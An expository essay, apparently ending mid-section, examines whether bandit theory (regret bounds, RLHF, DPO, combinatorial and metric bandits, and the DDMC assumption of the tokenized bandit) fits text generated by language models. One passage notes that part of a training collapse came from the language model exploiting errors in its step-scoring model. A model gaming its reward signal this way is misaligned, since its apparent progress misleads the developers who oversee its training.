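# Do bandit models of action fit the text that language models generate?

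## Bandits, language models and learning from preferences

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks one of several actions and receives a reward for it, but never sees the rewards the other actions would have given. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler faces a row of machines that look identical but pay differently, and can learn about a machine only by playing it. Statisticians have studied such problems since 1933. An early motive was medical trials, where a doctor sees how a patient does on one treatment but not how the same patient would have done on another.

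Theorists now apply the mathematics of bandits to language models. The developers of a chat model show people pairs of answers, record which answer each person prefers, and train the model to produce answers like the preferred ones. In much of the theory of this training, a whole answer counts as a single action, like one pull of a lever. The results theorists can prove depend on how they assume the actions are related. Those assumptions come from work on prices, adverts, films and points in space, and text may or may not satisfy them.

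### Arms, contexts and regret

In the basic version, as Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, sets it out, the learner has K actions, or arms, and T rounds. In round t it picks an arm a_t and observes a reward between 0 and 1, drawn from a fixed distribution that belongs to that arm. Write μ(a) for the average reward of arm a, and μ* for the highest of these averages. The regret after T rounds is

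R(T) = μ*·T − Σ_t μ(a_t),

which is the reward lost by comparison with playing the best arm every time. A learner stuck on an arm worth 0.1 less than the best has regret 0.1·T. A good learner has regret that grows more slowly than T, so that its average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

A bandit algorithm has to spend some rounds on arms that may turn out to be bad. The simplest algorithm in Slivkins's book tries every arm equally often and then stays with whichever did best. With the right number of trials per arm, its expected regret over T rounds is at most of order T^(2/3)·(K log T)^(1/3), where K is the number of arms. Better algorithms lower this bound, but it still depends on K if the rewards from one arm reveal nothing about the others.

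In a contextual bandit, the learner receives a piece of information, the context, before each choice. A news site may have a reader's location before it picks a headline, and the best headline in Lagos may be a poor one in Oslo. So the learner looks for a good policy rather than a single good arm. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each context.

The translation to language models is direct. The context is the prompt x, the action is the response y, and the policy is the language model itself. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, gives the reasons for stopping at one step: prompts come from a dataset, a response has no influence on which prompt comes next, and a single reward covers the entire response. (One can also count every token as a decision, which makes a different problem with different theorems.)

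### How many responses there are

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Given the prompt and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, draws one, appends it, and repeats. The probability of a whole response is the product of these steps:

π(y|x) = π(y_1|x) · π(y_2|x, y_1) · π(y_3|x, y_1, y_2) · …

If the three tokens of a very short response had probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the response would have probability 0.09.

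If each possible response is an arm, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 100,000^500 = 10^2500 arms for responses of length 500. Nearly all of these responses are gibberish, and a trained model gives them almost no probability. But even if only two continuations made sense at each position, there would still be 2^500 sensible responses, or about 10^150. For comparison, *Contextual Bandits with Large Action Spaces* (2022) describes problems with a million actions as a major challenge, both statistically and computationally.

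The difficulty is theoretical as well as computational. Valko (2016), in *Bandits on Graphs and Structures*, restates the classical result that, for any number of arms N, some reward distributions force an expected regret of at least (1/20)·min{√(NT), T} over T rounds. With 100 arms and a million rounds, the bound is 500, or a negligible 0.0005 per round. With 10^2500 arms, √(NT) exceeds T until T reaches 10^2500, so the minimum is T and the bound stays at 0.05 per round for any feasible number of rounds.

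The bound reflects a search for what *Contextual Bandits with Smooth Regret* (Zhu and Mineiro, 2022) calls a needle in a haystack. Suppose one response earns 1 and all the others earn 0. Each failed attempt then rules out only one response. The number of responses would matter far less if the learner could observe all their rewards after every round, but bandit feedback covers only the response that the model wrote. Prompts raise the same problem, since users rarely type the same long prompt twice, and a learner that could not carry anything over between prompts would start afresh almost every time.

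Zhu and Mineiro describe two ways to handle a very large set of actions, and a learner that generates text needs at least one of them. The first is to assume that actions are related, so that the reward of one response helps predict the rewards of others. For example, if the reward depends on d unknown numbers, the learner can estimate those numbers without trying most of the actions. The second is to compare the learner with a weaker benchmark than the single best action.

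### From comparisons to a reward

People find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to give one answer an absolute score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, takes an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the answers of many language models. Someone asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change, so the user should check. The person prefers the second answer. This preference is one bit of information about two responses, and we can't tell from it whether the person liked the correct name or the careful manner.

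To turn such bits into a reward, the theory supposes that there is a true reward r*(x, y) behind people's preferences, which nobody observes. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, then gives the probability that response A beats response B for the same prompt:

P(A beats B) = σ(r*(x, A) − r*(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If responses A and B have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If A's reward is higher by 1, its chance rises to 73%, and if it is higher by 3, to 95%. These chances depend only on the difference between the rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change any preference probability, so comparisons can't determine the absolute level of the reward.

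Developers estimate the true reward with a reward model. They usually take a pretrained language model and replace its final output layer with one that produces a single number. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the preferred response in a pair and y_l is the other. This is logistic regression on reward differences.

The whole procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It has three stages: fine-tune a pretrained model on example answers, fit a reward model to comparisons, then train the language model to score well on the reward model. A textbook bandit learner chooses its actions as it goes and sees the feedback at once, but preference training typically uses a fixed batch of comparisons that people have already labelled, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

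### The objective and its solution

A reward model is only an estimate, and it is most reliable on text like the text it learned from. If the third stage pursued the estimated reward and nothing else, the language model could drift towards strange responses that the reward model happens to overrate. The usual objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model π_ref, the model from which preference training starts:

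maximise (expected reward) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. For a given prompt, it is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two models give the same distribution and grows as their distributions move apart. The larger β is, the more heavily this divergence is penalized and the closer the model stays to its starting point, even when moving further away would earn more reward.

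This problem has an exact solution. For one prompt, define

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective and rearranging turns it into β log Z(x) − β·KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the unique optimum.

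The best policy shifts the reference model's probabilities towards responses with high reward. Suppose the reference model is twice as likely to produce response B as response A, A's reward is higher by 1, and β is 0.5. The shift multiplies the odds in favour of A by e² ≈ 7.4, so A becomes about 3.7 times as likely as B.

This solution differs from the slot machine one in two ways. The optimal policy spreads probability over more than one response, unless the reference model could only write one, and it stays tied to the reference model. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that, with rewards between 0 and 1, the optimal policy cannot raise or lower the probability of any response by more than a factor of exp(1/β). Theorists who work with this objective therefore measure regret against π*, with the penalty included, rather than against the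 best arm.

Nobody can compute the solution directly, because Z(x) is a sum over roughly 10^2500 responses. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes the formula as an idealised calculation for a finite set of actions, which explains the form of the objective but is not a method for listing every response. In practice, developers sample some responses, score them, and adjust the model's parameters step by step.

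Rafailov and colleagues found a way to make the formula useful without computing Z(x). Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term cancels. What remains is a preference probability written entirely in terms of two language models, both of which can supply the probability of any given response. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the separate reward model and minimises

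−log σ( β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) )

averaged over the comparisons. In the example above, A's odds against B rose by a factor of e², and β times the logarithm of that factor is 0.5 · 2 = 1, exactly the reward difference that produced the change. One can thus read a reward off any policy by comparing it with its reference model, up to a constant for each prompt.

Training on tasks with checkable outcomes, such as mathematics problems and code, replaces the reward model learned from human preferences with a rule or program that tests the result. The reward still usually comes once, for the complete response.

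### Where the one-action view came from

Machine translation researchers treated a whole text as one action years before chat models existed. In *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation*, Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy (2016) wanted a translation system to learn from users who could judge a translation but lacked the time or skill to correct it. "Structured prediction" means predicting an object with many interdependent parts, here a sentence. In each round the system receives a sentence, samples one translation, gets one number for its quality, and adjusts its weights.

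In their experiment, the number came from BLEU, an automatic score of overlap with a human translation that the learner never saw. They started with a system trained on European Parliament proceedings and adapted it to news commentary. Its BLEU score rose from 0.258 to 0.271, a little under half of the way to the 0.285 of a system with full training data from the news domain. Although they had posed the problem over an exponentially large set of outputs, an existing translator cut that set to a short list of candidates before learning began, and the learner only reordered the list.

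Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, dropped the list. Their neural network sampled translations word by word from its own distribution, and simulated feedback improved BLEU, on the usual 100-point scale, by up to 4.08 points on news commentary and 5.89 on TED talks. They also tried feedback in the form of pairwise preferences. They first had to train the network in the ordinary way on another domain so that its samples were worth judging. Their basic objective was expected loss with no KL penalty, so the pretrained model influenced the result only as a starting point.

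Cai (2025), in *One Framework to Rule Them All*, sees no marked algorithmic difference between interactive neural translation of this kind and RLHF. This seems right as a description of the training loop, but it does not explain why the loop works with so many possible actions. The early experiments suggest that much of its success depended on a good starting model.

### What the theory assumes about actions

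Some recent theorems seem to show that a large number of possible responses does not increase regret. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) studies the KL-regularized bandit with a finite number K of actions, and assumes that the true reward belongs to a known, finite class of candidate functions. When the learner observes rewards directly, the paper's regret bound does not contain K. The bound grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate functions, with powers of log T, and with a factor that depends on β.

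But K has not gone away. A class containing every way of giving K responses a reward of 0 or 1 would have 2^K members for a single prompt, and the logarithm of 2^K is proportional to K. The bound is useful only if someone can name a far smaller class that still contains the true reward, and naming one amounts to saying how the rewards of different responses hang together. Bandit theory offers several accounts of that, along with some that redefine the action or the benchmark. Applied to text, they are:

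- Unrelated arms: the reward of one response carries no information about the reward of any other.
- Additive rewards: the reward of a response is the sum of separate contributions from its tokens.
- Smoothness: responses that are close together, by some measure of distance, earn similar rewards.
- Linear features: the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the prompt and response.
- Token-by-token decisions: each token is an action of its own, chosen in light of the text so far.
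- A base distribution: good responses are not too rare under some fixed distribution that the learner can sample from, such as the reference model.

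## Responses as unrelated arms, and rewards that build up over tokens

When theorists call a response an arm, they usually mean only that the whole response receives a single reward. The classical lower bounds for bandits depend on the much stronger assumption that the reward of one response carries no information about the reward of any other.

A response often receives a single reward. A reward model produces one number for a complete answer. For mathematics problems, a rule usually compares the final answer with the known one and gives the whole solution a single score, as *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) describes.

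But an experiment in the same paper shows that responses are related. Cheng and colleagues trained a language model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, to score solution steps on PRM800K, a dataset in which people marked individual steps as right or wrong. They then used it to choose among 1,024 answers that a different model, Deepseek-7B, had written to each question in a test set. On the MATH problems, a single Deepseek answer was right 42.4% of the time, the most common of the 1,024 answers 57.4%, and the answer with the best score 62.6%. If responses were unrelated, labels on one set of solutions could not have helped in choosing among the others, and the top-scoring answer would have done no better than a random one. Some of the gain must come from what Qwen had learned before it saw any labels, but it learned that from other texts too.

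### The price of unrelated arms

The √(KT) lower bound on regret, for K unrelated arms and T rounds, goes back to work by Auer and others in 2002. The proof in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) uses a set of arms that are identical except for one. Every ordinary arm pays 1 with probability (1 − ε)/2 and otherwise pays nothing. One hidden arm pays 1 with probability (1 + ε)/2. Whatever the learner does, there is some position of the hidden arm for which its expected regret is at least

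Tε · (1 − 1/K − √(ε ln((1+ε)/(1−ε))) · √(T/2K)).

When T is larger than K, setting ε to a suitable multiple of √(K/T) turns this into the √(KT) bound. When K is far larger than T, the two subtracted terms vanish, leaving Tε. If ε = 0.9, one response succeeds 95% of the time and every other response succeeds 5% of the time. With K = 10^2500 and as many as 10^20 rounds, the learner loses 0.9 per round, the full gap between the best response and the others.

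With the constant of 1/20 that Auer and others proved for the bound, such a learner would need at least 25K rounds, where K is the number of arms, to reach an average regret of 0.01 per round. Here that is 2.5 × 10^2501 rounds.

A better algorithm wouldn't help, because known algorithms already come close to the bound. Slivkins describes one called successive elimination, which tries each remaining arm in turn and drops an arm once its highest plausible reward falls below another arm's lowest plausible reward. Its regret is at most of order √(KT log T), but with 10^2500 arms it would never finish its first pass. If the learner also treats S different prompts as unrelated, and they all come up about equally often, the bound rises to order √(SKT).

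### Scoring the parts

The oldest remedy is to assume that an action consists of parts and that its reward is the sum of the parts' rewards. The learner then needs to learn only about the parts, which are far fewer than their combinations. These problems are called combinatorial bandits. In routing, a standard example, a sender picks a path through a network for each packet, and the packet's delay is the sum of the delays on the path's links.

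Cohen, Hazan and Koren (2017), in *Tight Bounds for Bandit Combinatorial Optimization*, study a problem with d parts, where each action uses exactly k of them. In every round, the environment gives each part a loss between 0 and 1. The learner picks an action, incurs the sum of the losses of its k parts, and sees only that sum. One set of actions they study is structured like a text, with the learner picking one of n options for each of k positions, so d = kn. With 500 positions and 100,000 tokens, the learner has 50 million parts to learn about instead of 10^2500 responses.

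Cohen and colleagues proved that the best achievable regret is of order k^(3/2)·√(dT), up to logarithmic factors. Since the loss in one round can be as high as k, dividing by kT gives the average regret per round on a scale from 0 to 1, which is of order √(kd/T). This becomes small once T is well above kd, and kd is 2.5 × 10^10 in the text example. That is a lot of feedback, but far less than treating responses as unrelated arms would require, which is a number with an exponent in the thousands.

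Feedback on each part lowers the number much further. In a semi-bandit, the learner still receives the sum, but also sees the reward of every part it chose. *Tight Regret Bounds for Stochastic Combinatorial Semi-Bandits* (Kveton and Ashkan, 2014) analyses an algorithm for this problem whose regret is at most of order √(kdT log T). Without the logarithm, the same calculation gives an average of √(n/T), so T only has to exceed the vocabulary size, 100,000.

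Regret differs by a factor of k between the two kinds of feedback because of noise. In Cohen and colleagues' lower-bound construction, one random disturbance shifts the losses of all k parts together in each round, so a learner who sees only the total sees the disturbance multiplied by k. Similarly, a rater's mood might shift the score of every word in a response at once, and the learner would have to work out from the total which word was a good choice.

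For a language model, semi-bandit feedback would mean a reward for every token or, more realistically, for every step of a solution. Theorists disagree somewhat about how much these rewards help. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) shows how to turn data labelled only with totals into data with a reward for each step, but the conversion adds an error that grows when the data cover the relevant situations and actions poorly. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives a problem with only two actions, whose effects are not random, in which learning from one total is still harder than learning from step rewards. Both results assume the total is a sum of step rewards, though the 2026 paper also notes that a reward for a whole sequence can arise in other ways.

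### Negation, word order and one wrong step

Adding up a separate score for each word works badly for text. Consider the sentence "Arsenic is ___ ___", where the first gap takes "very" or "not" and the second takes "toxic" or "safe". Suppose a true sentence earns a reward of 1 and a false one earns 0. "Very toxic" and "not safe" are true, so their rewards add up to 2. "Very safe" and "not toxic" are false, so theirs add up to 0. But both pairs use the same four words in the same positions, so if each reward were the sum of fixed word scores, the two totals would be equal. No set of scores works, because the value of "not" depends on the word after it.

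Word order is also a problem. If a word has the same score wherever it appears, "Ana owes Ben £50" and "Ben owes Ana £50" earn the same reward. Cohen and colleagues' setup avoids this by giving each word a separate score for each position. But adding "Yes" to the front of the sentence moves every word to a new position, where the learner has to learn its score from scratch.

Suppose each correct step in a ten-step proof is worth 1 point. A proof with one false step scores 9 out of 10, although it proves nothing. People who use step scores to choose among finished solutions therefore often rank them by their lowest step score instead of the total. Cheng and colleagues applied the same idea to training and compared the sum of the step scores with their minimum.

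With the sum, training collapsed near the start. In one example, a model asked to rotate a complex number wrote three planning steps and then six solution steps, some of them wrong. The planning steps had high scores, so the sum made planning more likely and the faulty solution steps less likely. A model that keeps learning this way ends up planning and never solving anything. Using the minimum instead reduced the probability of the first incorrect step the most. Training then performed about as well as methods that check the final answer, in 30% as many training steps.

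This comparison doesn't cleanly test whether the true reward is a sum, because the step scores came from an imperfect model and part of the collapse came from the language model exploiting the scoring model's errors. The minimum step score isn't quite right as a reward either, because a solution may still be good if the solver makes a mistake, then notices and corrects it.

Any reward can be written as a sum over tokens if each token's score can depend on all the text before it. The score is then the change in reward when the token is added to the text so far, and these changes add up to the reward of the whole text. But this requires a separate unknown score for every token after every possible beginning, so the number of unknowns is again exponential in the length. Writing the reward as a sum therefore helps only if we restrict how the reward can change as the text grows.

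### The tokenized bandit

*Tokenized Bandit for LLM Decoding and Alignment* (Shin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a restriction. In each round, a user submits a prompt and the learner writes a response one token at a time, without being able to take any back. The learner must end the response with a special end token within a maximum length L, and sees a reward only then. The reward is the response's utility u plus noise. Unfinished texts also have a utility, although in general nobody observes it. Regret compares the learner's responses with the best complete response to each prompt.

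The problem has two versions. In the tokenized linear bandit, the prompt can change between rounds, but the utility is a weighted sum of d known features of the prompt and text. In the tokenized multi-armed bandit, the utility can be any function of the text, but the prompt is the same in every round.

Writing token by token doesn't make either version easier by itself. For the linear version, Shin and colleagues prove a worst-case regret of order T(1 − 1/2^(L−2)). In their construction, each prompt has one best response with utility 1, hidden at random among 2^L sequences, and a near-copy that differs only in the last token and has slightly lower utility. Everything else has utility 0, including unfinished texts, so the learner can't tell a good beginning from a bad one. Even a learner that knew the weights, which are trivial in this example, would still have to find the best response. For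 the fixed-prompt version, each complete sequence can be a separate arm. With n tokens in the vocabulary, the bound is of order min(√(n^L·T), T), which is the √(KT) bound with K = n^L, capped at T.

Their remedy is an assumption called "diminishing distance with more commons", or DDMC. Take any two texts y and z of the same length, and add the same token τ to the end of both. Then

|u(y:τ) − u(z:τ)| ≤ |u(y) − u(z)|,

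where y:τ means y followed by τ. Shared endings can bring the utilities of two texts closer together or leave the gap as it was, but they can never widen it. In a lay summary of *Tokenized Bandit for LLM Decoding and Alignment*, Shin and colleagues describe the assumption as "similar tokens lead to similar outcomes", which sounds milder than the formula. A reward that adds up over positions satisfies DDMC exactly, since the shared token adds the same amount to both texts. So the new assumption is a relaxation of the additive one.

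They also need a second assumption, "small single-level deviation". Let o be the best response, and let a be another sequence that first differs from it at position i. Up to and including that position, the utilities of the two sequences may differ by at most ε, where ε is of order 1/√T.

### Two algorithms that use it

The algorithm for the linear version is called EOFUL, for "excessive optimism under the face of uncertainty". In each round it does the following:

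1. From past responses and rewards, it estimates the weights by regression and draws a region around the estimate that very probably contains the true weights.
2. For every token in the vocabulary, it computes the highest utility that any weights in the region would give to the text so far plus that token.
3. It adds the token with the highest such value, and repeats until it adds the end token or reaches the maximum length.
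4. It submits the response, sees one reward, and updates the estimate and the region.

Its regret is at most of order cL√(dT log T). The factor c comes from a further assumption that the learner's uncertainty about an unfinished text is at most c times its uncertainty about the complete response. In Shin and colleagues' simulation, the ratio of these two uncertainties stayed below 1.25.

The comparison between EOFUL's response and the best one relies on DDMC. Suppose the algorithm has written k − 1 tokens and then adds the k-th token of the best response. By DDMC, the resulting text is no further behind the best response than the algorithm already was. The algorithm actually adds the token it estimates to be best, so the gap can grow only by its error in estimating utilities. The same argument applies to each earlier token, back to the first position where the responses differ, where the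 gap is at most ε. The total loss is therefore at most ε plus one estimation error per token.

The dependence on length is now linear instead of exponential. With d = 4,096 features, 500-token responses and c = 1, the bound drops below 1 per round after roughly 2 × 10^10 rounds, ignoring the constant hidden in "of order".

For a fixed prompt, the algorithm is GreedyETC ("explore then commit"). It builds the response one position at a time, using the method from Slivkins's book of trying every arm equally often and keeping the best. It first submits every one-token response N times and keeps the token with the highest average reward. Then it submits that token followed by each possible second token, again N times each, and so on. When the response is complete, it submits that response for the remaining rounds. With N = T^(2/3)·(log T)^(1/3), the regret is at most of order n·L·T^(2/3)·(log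 T)^(1/3). For n = 100,000 tokens and a length of L = 500, this bound is less than T only after about 7 × 10^24 rounds on the same prompt.

The procedure is an odd way to write, because it chooses the first word of an essay by finding the one-word essay that readers like best. This works only if the ranking of very short responses predicts the ranking of the long ones that begin with them. A slightly modified form of DDMC, with an end token after each text, guarantees that it does.

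### Why DDMC is not submodularity

Researchers usually justify greedy algorithms, which add the best-looking item at each step, by submodularity, the property of diminishing returns. *Submodularity on Hypergraphs* (2018) defines this property for sets as an item adding at least as much value to a small set as to any larger set that contains the small one. If adding items also never lowers the value, a greedy algorithm reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value for a given number of items. *Maximizing Sequence-Submodular Functions and its Application to Online Advertising* (Alaei, Makhdoumi and Malekian, 2010) extended the guarantee to sequences, where order matters.

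*Multi-objective Evolutionary Algorithms are Generally Good* (2021) compares three versions of submodularity for sequences. The weakest, prefix submodularity, looks most like DDMC. It requires a token to add at least as much to the beginning of a text as to a longer text that continues it. DDMC instead compares two texts of equal length and limits the gap between them, rather than the gain from the token.

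Neither diminishing returns nor DDMC implies the other. Suppose a text's utility is the number of different animals it mentions. Returns diminish, since a second "cat" adds nothing. But the texts "cat" and "dog" both have utility 1, and adding "cat" to each leaves the first at 1 and raises the second to 2. The gap grows from 0 to 1, which violates DDMC. Now suppose the utility is the square of a text's length. Texts of equal length always have equal utility, so DDMC holds, but each new token adds more than the one before.

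Shin and colleagues also prove that, under DDMC and with a known utility, greedy choice comes within ε of the best response, where ε is the single-level deviation. They suggest this explains why greedy decoding, in which a language model always picks its most probable next token, works so well on many tasks. The utility in greedy decoding is the model's own probability for the text. However, probabilities don't satisfy DDMC in general. If "San" and "New" are equally probable openings, the gap between them is zero, but adding "Francisco" to both makes it large.

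### What a changed token would cost

DDMC has trouble with ordinary text. If someone asks for a European country and its capital, "France:" and "Spain:" are equally good ways to begin, but adding "Paris" makes the first answer right and the second wrong. Giving the two openings different utilities could leave room for this later gap, but the choice between them would then violate small single-level deviation, because either can begin a perfect answer.

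The two assumptions together have a more general consequence. Take the best response o, with m tokens, and replace only its i-th token, so that the new response a has the same length and the same tokens everywhere else. Write o(1:j) for the first j tokens of o. By small single-level deviation,

|u(o(1:i)) − u(a(1:i))| ≤ ε.

The next token is the same in both responses, so by DDMC the gap after it is still at most ε. The same holds for the token after that, and so on to the end, which gives

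|u(o) − u(a)| ≤ ε.

So changing any one token of the best response lowers its reward very little. This follows from the argument Shin and colleagues use in their regret proof to track the gap through a response, applied here to a response with one changed token. In their simulation, T was 10,000, so 1/√T was 0.01.

Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 × 24?" and the best response is "17 × 24 = 408." Change the last digit to 9. A program that checks the answer gives the first response 1 and the second 0, and under the two assumptions the difference should have been about 0.01. The same happens with "It is not safe to mix bleach and ammonia." Replace "not" with "quite" and the advice becomes dangerous, at a supposed cost of 0.01. (If one simply drops "not", the response becomes a token shorter and everything after it shifts, so the derivation doesn't apply directly. Putting another word in its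 place keeps the lengths equal.)

Allowing a larger ε doesn't avoid this, because the proof leaves a possible loss of ε in every round. If ε stays fixed as T grows, the regret bound grows in proportion to T. It is also strange for ε to depend on T, since how much a wrong digit matters has nothing to do with how many rounds a learner intends to play.

Research on reasoning models gives an idea of how common such tokens are. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) looks for "forking tokens", where a different choice can change the course of a solution, in answers to problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition. The most prominent were variables, digits, and signs such as "=", "−" and "+", and 83% of the forks in one set of problems came in the middle of a key reasoning step or right after it. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives an accounting example in which a model must decide whether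 two figures mean the same thing. The outcome depended on three choices, including one between "2024" and "2023" and another between "different" and "consistent".

This evidence is less direct than the examples of the digit and the "not", because a model writes something different after a fork, whereas DDMC compares texts that continue in the same way. But if a single sign can determine how a solution turns out, it is hard to believe that the first departure from the best response always has almost no effect on the reward.

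### The published check

Shin and colleagues tested DDMC on TruthfulQA, a dataset about truthfulness, and HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. They joined each question to its answer, cut pairs of these texts to equal lengths, and grouped the pairs by how many tokens the two texts shared at the end. They represented each text as a vector by running it through Llama-3-8B-Instruct and averaging the last-layer vectors over all the tokens (mean pooling).

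They measured the distance between two texts both as the difference between the sums of their vectors' 4,096 coordinates and as the Euclidean distance between the vectors. For each group, they reported the mean and variance of the distance. On both datasets and with both measures, the mean tended to fall as the number of shared final tokens rose, and it fell faster on HH-RLHF. Two more datasets and three more distance measures gave similar results. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that they verified the assumption "in an average sense", but still take the results to justify it.

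The results do show that texts with longer shared endings tend to have closer embeddings, but averaging over tokens would produce much of this effect whatever the texts meant. If two texts have m tokens each and a shared token adds the same vector to both, the difference between their averages is multiplied by m/(m+1). Adding ten shared tokens to two ten-token texts would therefore halve the difference. In a real model, the shared token's vector depends somewhat on the text before it, so the reduction is not exactly this size, but averaging still reduces the distance.

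The weights are another weakness. The test didn't use anyone's preferences, and there is no reason to think that the sum of 4,096 coordinates measures whether an answer is true or helpful. Replacing "not" with "quite" could reverse a reader's judgement of an answer while barely changing its embedding.

DDMC is a claim about every pair of texts and every shared token, and the regret proof applies it to one particular pair, the learner's text and the best response. The average gap across a group of pairs can fall even if many of them violate DDMC. For example, it could fall if the gap shrank slightly for 99 pairs but grew sharply for the hundredth, where the shared token was "Paris".

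The simulation in the same paper gives some evidence against the assumptions. It defined a response's utility by combining the language model's own probabilities with a weighted sum of embedding coordinates. Among the few responses printed with their utilities, the greedy benchmark scored −2.99 in one late round and EOFUL scored −1.57. A comparison method with deliberately wrong weights produced a sentence that broke down into character codes, and it scored 56.36. Shin and colleagues conclude that greedy decoding is not always optimal. But with DDMC and a small single-level deviation, greedy choice should have come very close to the best response, so at least one condition of the theorem failed in this simulation. The example also shows that this artificial utility has little to do with quality, which they concede.

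### The defence, and looking further ahead

Shin and colleagues defend DDMC by arguing that the longer the ending two responses share, the more alike they should feel to read. This is plausible for tone and style, since a long, friendly reply stays friendly if one adjective in its first line changes. It is much less plausible for correctness, because one early word can make the rest of a response false.

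For small single-level deviation, they argue that one more token hardly matters late in a long text, and that early on there isn't enough text for the utilities to differ much. They add that one can restrict the learner to the model's most probable tokens, all of which should be reasonable. But "2023" and "2024" may both be reasonable continuations when only one is correct. An older study, *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024), examined whether forks were just improbable tokens that had led a model astray. It found almost no correlation between a token's probability and the chance that it was a fork, and many of the clearest forks were highly probable tokens. If that still holds for newer models, restricting the learner to probable tokens will leave many of the clearest forks in place.

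Shin and colleagues also offer a weaker assumption, k-DDMC, under which the gap may widen along the way but must be no larger after k shared tokens than before them. The algorithms for this assumption try every possible block of k tokens, add the best one, and repeat. They outline how the regret proofs would carry over and leave the details to the reader. The computation needed grows quickly with k. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^10 blocks of two and 10^15 blocks of three. Even with only the 15 most probable tokens at each position, there are 759,375 blocks of five.

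With "France: Paris" and "Spain: Paris", the harm from a bad token is permanent, so looking ahead doesn't help as it would if the harm were temporary. Shin and colleagues sensibly assume that extra end tokens after a finished response don't change its utility. For any k, we can therefore add end tokens to both answers until they share k tokens after the country, and the gap in utility remains. The one-token derivation also still works if we pad both responses until the number of shared tokens after the change is a multiple of k. Then k-DDMC and small single-level deviation together again limit the utility lost through the change to ε.

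## Whether similar texts earn similar rewards

DDMC relates two texts by the tokens they share at the end. Bandit theorists more often define a distance between actions and assume that close actions earn similar rewards. A shopkeeper who knows how well something sells at £9.99 also knows roughly how well it would sell at £9.95. If text worked this way, rating one answer would also tell us something about every answer near it.

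The exact assumption is the Lipschitz condition. For any two responses y and z to the same prompt,

|r(y) − r(z)| ≤ L · dist(y, z),

where dist is a distance that the learner knows and L is a constant that limits how steeply the reward can change. If L is 2 and two responses are 0.05 apart, their rewards differ by at most 0.1. Kleinberg, Slivkins and Upfal (2013), in *Bandits and Experts in Metric Spaces*, worked out what a learner can achieve under this condition for any choice of distance. One of their motivating examples is a website with thousands of banner ads, which can't test every ad separately but can group them by product category and generalize from one ad to similar ones.

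### How an algorithm uses a distance

The simplest method is to divide the space of actions into regions of diameter δ, pick one representative from each, and run an ordinary bandit algorithm on the representatives. The best action may not be a representative, but some representative is within δ of it, so this loses at most Lδ of reward per round. The algorithm also loses about √(NT) over T rounds while finding the best of the N representatives.

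Smaller regions reduce the first loss but increase N. A space has covering dimension d if about δ^(−d) regions of diameter δ are enough to cover it. With L = 1, the total regret is then about

√(δ^(−d) · T) + δT.

The two terms are equal when δ = T^(−1/(d+2)), which gives regret of order T^((d+1)/(d+2)), ignoring logarithmic factors. Kleinberg, Slivkins and Upfal show that this rate holds in any space of covering dimension d, and that for each d there are spaces where no algorithm can achieve a smaller exponent. The hard cases are again needle-in-a-haystack problems, where the reward is nearly flat except for a narrow bump.

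The average regret per round is T^(−1/(d+2)), so reaching an average of 0.1 takes about 10^(d+2) rounds. That is 1,000 rounds for d = 1 and 10^22 for d = 20. A learner that received a billion ratings a second would need about 300,000 years to complete 10^22 rounds. Halving the average regret would take 4 million times as long.

For text, the usual distance is between embeddings, and these often have thousands of coordinates. The dimension that matters could be much lower, because real responses to a prompt may fill only a thin part of the space. (Strictly speaking, any finite set of responses has covering dimension zero, but only because one can eventually give each of 10^2500 responses its own region. What matters is how fast the number of regions grows at the sizes a learner would use.)

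Kleinberg and colleagues also give a better method, the zooming algorithm, which starts with a coarse set of arms and adds new ones mainly where rewards have been high. The same regret formula then applies with d replaced by the zooming dimension, which measures how many regions it takes to cover the arms that are nearly as good as the best one, rather than all the arms. If the reward falls in proportion to the distance from a single best arm, the zooming dimension is 0, and reaching an average regret of 0.1 takes on the order of 100 rounds. If the reward has a single rounded peak in d-dimensional space, the zooming dimension is d/2. With 20 dimensions it is therefore 10, and reaching the same average regret takes about 10^12 rounds.

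Text is probably less favourable than either of these cases. Most questions have many good answers in very different words, so the near-best responses don't form a small cluster around one point unless the distance measure places paraphrases close together.

### Edit distance

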